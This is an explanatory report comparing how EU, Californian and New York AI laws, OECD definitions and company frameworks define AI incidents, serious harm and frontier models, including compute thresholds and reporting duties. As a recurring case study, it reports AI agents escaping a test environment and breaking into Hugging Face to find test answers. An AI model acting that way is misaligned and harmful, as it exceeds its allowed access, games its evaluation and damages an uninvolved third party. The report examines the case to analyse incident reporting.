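# How AI laws, company frameworks and standards define incident, serious harm and frontier model

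## What does a legal definition decide in AI safety rules?

AI safety rules set out what developers of advanced AI must do about severe risks and what they must report when something goes wrong. These rules come from the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, laws in other countries, AI companies' own policies, and international standards. All of them depend on defined terms. A law on "frontier models" covers only models that fit its definition, which in the three state laws means broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A duty to report a "serious incident" applies only to events that fit the definition of that phrase. Definitions differ from text to text, and even "incident" has no settled legal meaning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU, California and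 New York laws each define some severe kind of incident but not "incident" itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Nobody was physically injured and the monetary harm was limited, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). In August, an official of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI law, SB 53, according to Brandon Pho of Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the same hack was reportable under the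 EU AI Act. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI.

One of the four kinds of event on California's list is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Much of the difficulty comes from the last five words. Without them, the absence of injuries would no longer settle whether an event qualifies. The question would be whether agents that escape a test environment amount to a loss of control, a concept that Arnold and Llerena consider hard to define in its own right.

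### The parts of a reporting duty

A rule that requires a company to report an AI incident has to specify who must report, which events count, how much harm is needed, how the AI must have contributed, what the developer must know, how soon it must report, and to whom. The duty applies only if the company, the event, the harm, the AI's role and the developer's knowledge all meet the rule's criteria.

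Who must report an incident usually depends on what a company does and where it does business. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Reporting rules can also leave out whoever finds the problem. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. If a reporting rule covered only the model's developer, Hugging Face would not have had to report the break-in.

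The event a definition covers may be narrow, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or as broad as any "malfunctioning". Sidhu and colleagues also list counting as an unsolved problem, including when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. By Pho's account, some 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and presumably nobody would file a separate report for each. It is harder to decide how to count a failure that recurs over several weeks in different tests.

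A definition of harm needs to specify a kind and an amount. Some texts give the amount in numbers. In SB 53, for example, catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Others use adjectives such as "serious", so a regulator or court has to decide the amount later. Numbers are clearer, but they may not help much early on, since a company rarely knows the final cost of a break-in during its first week.

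Definitions differ in how directly the AI must cause the harm. The EU definition of a serious incident covers an event that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, whereas California's loss-of-control item uses the word "causing". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, and the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. "Indirectly" is wide enough to cover that whole chain, but "causing" leaves room to argue about whose act was the cause. Some definitions also distinguish harm done by an AI from attacks on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on case studies of nine safety-critical industries, covers only harms that the AI causes and excludes cases in which outsiders compromise it.

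The developer's knowledge normally determines when the reporting period starts. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Without the second starting point, a company could delay reporting by putting off its determination. Arnold and Llerena raise a more basic objection to triggers that depend on complicated facts. Developers often can't tell whether a model deceived them, or whether an event shows that the risk to the public has grown, without the information that the report is meant to produce.

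A reporting deadline can be a fixed number of days or a looser standard. Providers of the EU's most capable class of models must report "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. Article 73 of the same Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems, has fixed limits that vary with the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. So under Article 73 the way a company classifies the harm also determines how long it has. (The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.)

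In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The codified text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office's reporting mechanism to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) give the purpose as enabling the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if threatening capabilities emerge. These four items may not be enough for that. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to know to judge the Hugging Face break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape and how long OpenAI took to notice, but a short plain description need not include any of it.

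### Realised harm, hazard and near miss

Definitions differ most basically in whether they require harm to have already happened. Realised harm has occurred, a hazard could lead to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, has published definitions that distinguish the three. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases them on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments.

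| OECD term | What must happen | Which harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Harm results, directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system | Injury or harm to people's health; disruption of the running of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
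| Serious AI incident | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation or breach of the same rights and laws; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident disrupts the functioning of a community or society | Disruption that may test or exceed the community's capacity to cope with its own resources |
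| AI hazard | An AI incident has not occurred but could plausibly result from the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system | Any harm in the AI incident row |
| Serious AI hazard | The same, but the plausible result is a serious AI incident or an AI disaster | Any harm in the serious AI incident or AI disaster rows |

Every AI disaster is a serious AI incident, and every serious AI incident is an AI incident. All these definitions cover an "event, circumstance or series of events", a phrase that Perset and Aranda chose so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. The accompanying notes widen the definitions by counting psychological harm as harm to health, and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. They also include misuse, whether intentional or not, and harm that arises while a company is still developing a system.

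The OECD classes near misses as AI hazards, but a hazard can also be an existing condition in which nothing has happened yet. For example, an undiscovered flaw that could let an AI agent out of a test environment is already a hazard. If an agent gets out through the flaw but is stopped at another company's login page, that is a near miss, and still a hazard. If the agent gets in and the other company has to pay for the clean-up, the financial harm makes the event an AI incident.

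The Hugging Face break-in seems to belong in that last group. Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI's models imposed "a real cost on an uninvolved third party", which is enough under the OECD's reading of property harm, even if no one was injured. Whether it was a *serious* AI incident depends on whether the harm to property was serious, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. They also don't say how probable harm must be to meet the word "plausibly" in the hazard definition. Many events could plausibly lead to some harm to somebody's property, so a law that used that definition as its trigger without narrowing it would probably bring in more reports than an agency could read.

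The OECD's definitions are deliberately open. Its summary of *Defining AI incidents and related terms* describes the aim as international interoperability, with flexibility for each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards to address. The definitions bind no company, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses their terms, and its 2025 proposal for a common reporting framework builds on the definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, instead counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system as an incident, including near misses that the OECD would class as hazards.

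### Model and system, developer and deployer

Two more pairs of terms affect who must report and what they must report. A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is a model together with whatever makes it usable. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the AI Act that a model is not a system on its own and needs further components, such as a user interface. The Act separates the two terms for legal certainty, according to *Recital 97* in its explanatory preamble.

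EU law does not define "AI agent", but the Commission's view is that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model and will itself count as a system. When an agent breaks into a computer network, the model supplies the skill, while the software around it supplies the tools and the network connection. A rule that mentions only one of them therefore leaves room for dispute about whether it covers the other. For example, under Article 3 of the EU AI Act a serious incident has to involve an AI *system*, but Article 55 requires providers of certain *models* to report serious incidents.

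A developer builds the AI and a deployer puts it to use. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider", roughly a person or body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist with an agent on a home computer is not a deployer.

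Commercial AI often involves more than two parties. One company trains a model, a second (which the Act calls a downstream provider) builds it into a customer-service product, and a bank uses the product. If the product gives the bank's customers ruinous instructions, the bank hears about it first, but the company that trained the model is best placed to find out why. Sidhu and colleagues note more generally that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. A duty placed only on the developer therefore depends on deployers telling it about the harm they see. The Hugging Face case was simpler in this respect, since OpenAI had built the models and was running them itself.

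### Statutes, codes, standards and company frameworks

The legal force of a definition depends on the kind of document it appears in. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and violations can bring penalties. According to the law firm WSGR, providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU face penalties of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the AI Office can also request a model's withdrawal in serious cases. A code of practice is voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the AI Act, and a company that declines to sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. A standard is a technical specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, and companies adopt it by choice unless a law or contract requires it. A safety framework is a developer's own document describing which severe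 risks it tracks and how it will address them, and the developer can ordinarily change it at will.

California's SB 53 gives safety frameworks some legal force. It holds developers to the commitments they publish but, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, doesn't prescribe a standard for what those commitments must contain. A definition that a company wrote for itself can therefore determine whether it broke the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law because it had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not published them for its latest models. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. An accusation from a watchdog fits a prediction in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*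 (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general because SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

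## Which models and developers do the rules cover?

A company has to report an AI incident only if the law covers both the company and the model involved. In ordinary use, a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). That standard shifts whenever somebody releases a better model, so a developer planning a training run couldn't rely on it. The EU and the three American states therefore use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations and the states' is 10^26, ten times higher. (South Korea has a compute threshold of its own.)

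### Estimating training compute

Training compute is a total number of operations, not a number per second. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more operations.

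For a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model has systemic risk, because the total is nearly three times the EU threshold. California would not treat it as a frontier model, because the total is about a quarter of California's threshold. To pass 10^26 with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 56 trillion tokens.

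Many current models use a "mixture of experts" design instead of a dense one. Each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the parameters active for each token, which can be far fewer than the total. Another method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve in practice, and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of peak, would need about 78 days to train the hypothetical model. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method, but both require figures that developers mostly keep private.

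### The EU test

The EU rules discussed here apply only to general-purpose AI models. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add an indicative threshold. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess or weather model above that threshold does not qualify, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

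Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, but only providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model belongs to that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. That total includes all compute used to improve the model before release, and the Act's preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

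A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished. With the notice, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite the compute used to train it. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

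The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy use of training, benchmark results, and the model's reach in the EU market. A model with 10,000 registered business users meets the reach criterion, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation.

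Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the hypothetical model above, a third is 9 × 10^24 operations. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

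Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. A bank that trained the hypothetical model further on a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider. Under this rule, the bank's customers would depend on the original developer for incident reports about the model, even if the bank's changes caused the problem. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

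### The state test

In California, New York and Illinois, the definition of a frontier model includes a compute threshold. The California Legislature defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Officials cannot extend the law to a model just below the threshold, however capable it is, and a developer cannot exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless.

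SB 53 counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" towards the total. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. If the developer of the hypothetical model used another 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.07 × 10^26, and the model would become a frontier model. The EU also counts synthetic data, which SB 53 doesn't mention, so the same model could have different totals under the EU's rules and SB 53.

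The state laws treat companies that modify other developers' models differently than the EU does. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute. Someone who lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model hasn't used that much compute, so they don't seem to become a frontier developer. Under this reading, a company could put 5 × 10^25 operations of its own into another developer's model, far more than the EU's one-third rule would usually allow, and still have no duties under SB 53. However, the state definitions cover a model from the start of training, even if the developer never releases it.

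A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small frontier developer owned by a company with revenue above that threshold is also large. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sells little has lighter duties. If its revenue passes $500 million partway through a year, those lighter duties still apply until the following January.

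Most of SB 53's duties apply only above both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The main ones divide as follows.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No additional duty |
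| Transparency report with each new frontier model | Give contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Models in internal use | None | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months |
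| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
| Staff who work on safety risks (California) | Do not retaliate if they report a serious danger or a violation | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Additional state requirements | None | File a disclosure statement and help pay for oversight in New York and Illinois; hire an independent auditor every year in Illinois, from 2028 |

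Smaller frontier developers must therefore report incidents in both California and New York, but only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to report. These penalties are at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, and up to $3 million for repeated violations under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For foundation models below 10^26 operations, California encourages but does not require developers to report.

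RAISE also has a geographical limit that SB 53 lacks. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

### Earlier tests based on cost and distillation

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy through President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2024, California's first frontier model bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold but also required the training to cost more than $100 million. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, AGORA's archived copy of the bill, sets out a separate test for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million, as reasonably assessed by the developer from the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning began. The dollar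 amounts would have risen with inflation from 2026, and a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation.

When computing gets cheaper, a cost test can stop covering a model that is just as capable. On chips like those in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, and SB 1047 would have covered it. At $1.40, the same run costs about $97 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold. Adjusting the threshold upwards for inflation would have put the run even further below it.

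Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for a different reason. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, he warned that focusing on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to a compute threshold as much as to a cost threshold, but SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure. It replaced the cost of the model with the developer's revenue as the test for who should carry the heavier duties. The committee's analysis lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

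Revenue is also easier for outsiders to check than training cost, which the developer would have assessed itself. That may have been part of its appeal, though revenue measures how well a company can bear regulation, not how dangerous its models are. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

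New York took longer to drop its cost test. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* describes the version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025. Under that version, a frontier model was one trained with both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model, whatever its own training compute, if the compute cost of distillation exceeded $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a more capable one.

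Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which became law in March 2026, before any of the duties took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. It also removed the distillation clause and the cost test. These changes seem to reflect a wish to match California more than a judgement that distilled models are safe. Under the original text, a company that spends $200 million on compute and earns $100 million would have been a large developer, but it now has only the lighter duties. A distilled model that costs $10 million to train would have been a frontier model, but it is now covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

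### Is compute still a good proxy for capability?

A compute threshold works well if the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most computation. Better training methods weaken that link because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, while the threshold stays the same.

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much.

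This is strong evidence against the 10^26 threshold. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them has a downside for Anthropic. However, the disclosure doesn't give a figure for each model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so an incomplete count does not explain them. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, are above 10^26, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it.

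If that guess is right, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, but many of its models are not frontier models. California's duty to report covers only incidents that involve a frontier model, so Anthropic would have to report a critical safety incident that involved Fable, but not the same conduct by an Opus model below the threshold.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also argued that relying on the threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. If the agents ran on models trained with less than that, the break-in could not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53 even if it had injured or killed someone. But the models were OpenAI's, and McCandlish conceded that Anthropic does not have access to other developers' training data, so this part of the argument is hard to rely on.

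In 2025, many people expected the opposite problem. The committee analysis of SB 53 cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take roughly 100 times as much compute as in 2023. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that cheaper and more plentiful computing could bring more developers into scope over time. Both things can happen at once. A company with plenty of chips and mediocre methods may cross 10^26 with an unremarkable model, while a more efficient competitor stays below the line with a better one. (A developer could also stay below it on purpose.)

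Distillation creates a similar gap, because the new model gets much of its capability from computation done earlier for another model. SB 53 has no equivalent of the clause that New York dropped. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, so producing training text with a large model would add to the new model's total, but the much larger amount of computation used to train the large model presumably would not.

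The thresholds also leave out inference, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. Giving a model more time to work on a problem, or running many copies together, can produce results that a single quick answer would not. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If 700 agents, about the number in the Hugging Face attack, each ran on the hypothetical model and generated 10 million tokens, they would use about 4 × 10^21 operations in total. That is less than a thousandth of the model's training compute, and their operator could use a hundred times as much computation without changing the model's legal status.

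The main argument for keeping compute as a criterion is that developers can calculate it before training starts. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and the results depend on the testers' skill. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a consultation page on SB 53's definitions, says the law favours definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is much harder to verify when developers keep their figures secret. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires do not have to include those figures.

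Better algorithms may mostly help those who already have a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements do little for small training runs and more for large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. The paper is about how fast AI might improve itself, not about regulation, but if the pattern is common, a compute threshold can continue to separate the leading companies from small developers even as methods improve. This supports having a threshold, but not necessarily at 10^26, because most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, one of the leading companies, fall below that number.

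How much efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold also depends on the threshold's legal effect. The expert group that advised Newsom after the veto agreed with earlier researchers that a single metric is inadequate, and pointed to the AI Act's additional criteria as more flexible. The EU threshold only creates a presumption, so the Commission can also designate a capable model that was trained with less compute. California has no such power, so efficiency gains weaken its test much more.

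Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models, down from the 10^26 it called a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expects the change might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also wants regulation to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. The lower threshold would close much of the present gap, but if efficiency keeps improving, 10^25 will eventually leave a similar one.

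Nobody outside the companies has a reliable count of the models above either threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the number has grown less than the pace of new releases would imply. Official lists should eventually help. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and New York's new oversight office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The New York list will name companies, so it won't show which of their models exceed the threshold.

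### Who can change the thresholds?

The EU threshold is the easiest to change. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within a set period. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. As of October 2026 the figure was still 10^25, according to Rijo. The one-third rule appears only in guidelines, so the Commission can revise it without a delegated act.

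Only the Legislature can change California's thresholds, which are set in the statute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend annual updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes, so a bill now before Congress could eventually affect the state's definition. According to the committee analysis, the recommendations might go beyond compute and revenue to criteria based on capabilities. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

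The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. As of August, the state's register of agency reports (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no filing.

New York's oversight office has somewhat more power. It can adopt rules to implement RAISE and consider additional reporting requirements, and from 2028 its annual report can recommend changes to the law. But the thresholds are in the statute, so changing them would probably still take a vote of the legislature. Illinois's thresholds are also in its statute.

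No 2026 law has changed California's thresholds, but which companies the rules should cover is an open question again. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) describes that choice as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks. Eight days after the report appeared, Newsom's office released recommendations for stricter rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, that would include companies far below both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The announcement's list of proposals doesn't set a new threshold or define an AI company, so a small developer can't yet tell whether the standards would apply to it.

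## What is a serious incident in European Union law?

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) someone's death or serious harm to their health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is serious and irreversible
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
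- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of these outcomes is enough, and harm to a single person can suffice. But the harm must have happened, so there is no serious incident if an AI system nearly causes a fatal accident and an operator prevents it. The severity required varies. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, a disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations has no severity qualifier.

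The Act doesn't define "serious" or "irreversible". Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025, though that guidance would not bind the courts. The Commission published a draft on September 26, 2025, and took comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

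### The four kinds of harm

The draft sets a fairly low bar for harm to health. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, "serious" covers life-threatening illness or injury, hospitalisation, chronic disease, serious psychological conditions and harm to a foetus. Temporary impairment also counts, so a patient who recovers fully may still have suffered serious harm. So does medical treatment needed to prevent one of these outcomes. If an AI system recommends a dangerous dose and doctors have to treat the patient to avert lasting injury, the system's provider would have to report it.

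The threshold is much higher for critical infrastructure, where a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft draws on two EU directives, NIS2 on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) on protecting essential services. A disruption is serious if, for example, it creates an imminent threat to life, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities. It is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore the service without long lead times. The draft's examples, as listed by Freshfields, include physical infrastructure that has to be rebuilt, contaminated water, lost patient records, a permanently disabled power substation and the loss of a satellite.

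This is a generous reading of "irreversible", because engineers can replace a substation eventually. It still leaves out most outages. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for a day and the operator then restored it, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The provider would have to report it only if it also led to one of the other harms, such as a death. A provider that can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should file an initial report anyway. (A second law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), lists rebuilding and contamination as signs that a disruption is *serious*. That would leave "irreversible" with less explanation.)

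The draft departs furthest from the statute in its treatment of fundamental rights. Read literally, Article 3(49) covers any infringement of obligations intended to protect those rights, including a single discriminatory rejection of a job applicant. Under the draft, only serious violations that affect many people are reportable. Freshfields gives the examples of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people by name or neighbourhood, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The narrower reading is practical, since the literal one could make every minor breach of data protection or equality law that involves AI a serious incident. But this is the only one of the definition's four parts that omits the word "serious", and a court could well conclude that the legislators left it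 out on purpose.

Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. For a delivery robot that cost €8,000, that threshold would be €400. Damage of €300 would fall below it, and damage of €500 might still not be serious if the robot kept working. DLA Piper adds other considerations, including the cost of repairs, the property's cultural or historical significance, and the effect on people's livelihoods.

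This test suits physical objects better than computer systems. A hacked server usually works again after a clean-up, and most data has no purchase price. The main cost of a break-in is often the time staff spend investigating it. The OECD's notes count financial loss as harm to property, but it is less clear that the Commission's draft does. The same break-in could therefore be an AI incident under the OECD's definition but not a serious incident under EU law.

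For environmental harm, the Commission refers to existing EU instruments. A provider should consider how long the damage lasts, how far it extends, whether it can be reversed, and what condition the environment was in beforehand.

### Incident, malfunction and indirect cause

The AI system must also have had an incident or malfunction. DLA Piper reports that the draft describes incidents as unplanned deviations in a system's performance, particularly those with actual or potential negative consequences. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance levels in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission does not want a strict distinction between the two. Its examples include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are common in software and count as serious incidents only if one of the four harms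 follows.

Under the draft's "but for" test, an AI system directly causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the system. Causation is indirect when the harm is a secondary effect, often because a person acted on the system's output. For example, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a physician relies on the result, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. The physician's decision does not release the AI system's provider from its duty to report.

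Another of the draft's examples, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan, fits the definition less well. One refused loan is not an injury, an infrastructure failure or damage to property, and under the draft's threshold an infringement of one person's rights is not reportable either. Presumably the provider would have to report the fault only once it had affected many applicants.

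According to DLA Piper, the draft limits causation to systems used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents that result from incorrect or unexpected use, but treats unexpected behaviour as a possible malfunction. If a company gives an AI agent an ordinary task and the agent breaks into somebody's network to complete it, only the behaviour was unexpected, so the exclusion should not apply. Deliberate misuse by a criminal is harder to classify, because developers foresee much of it and test their models for it, and would struggle to call all of it unexpected.

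### One definition for two reporting duties

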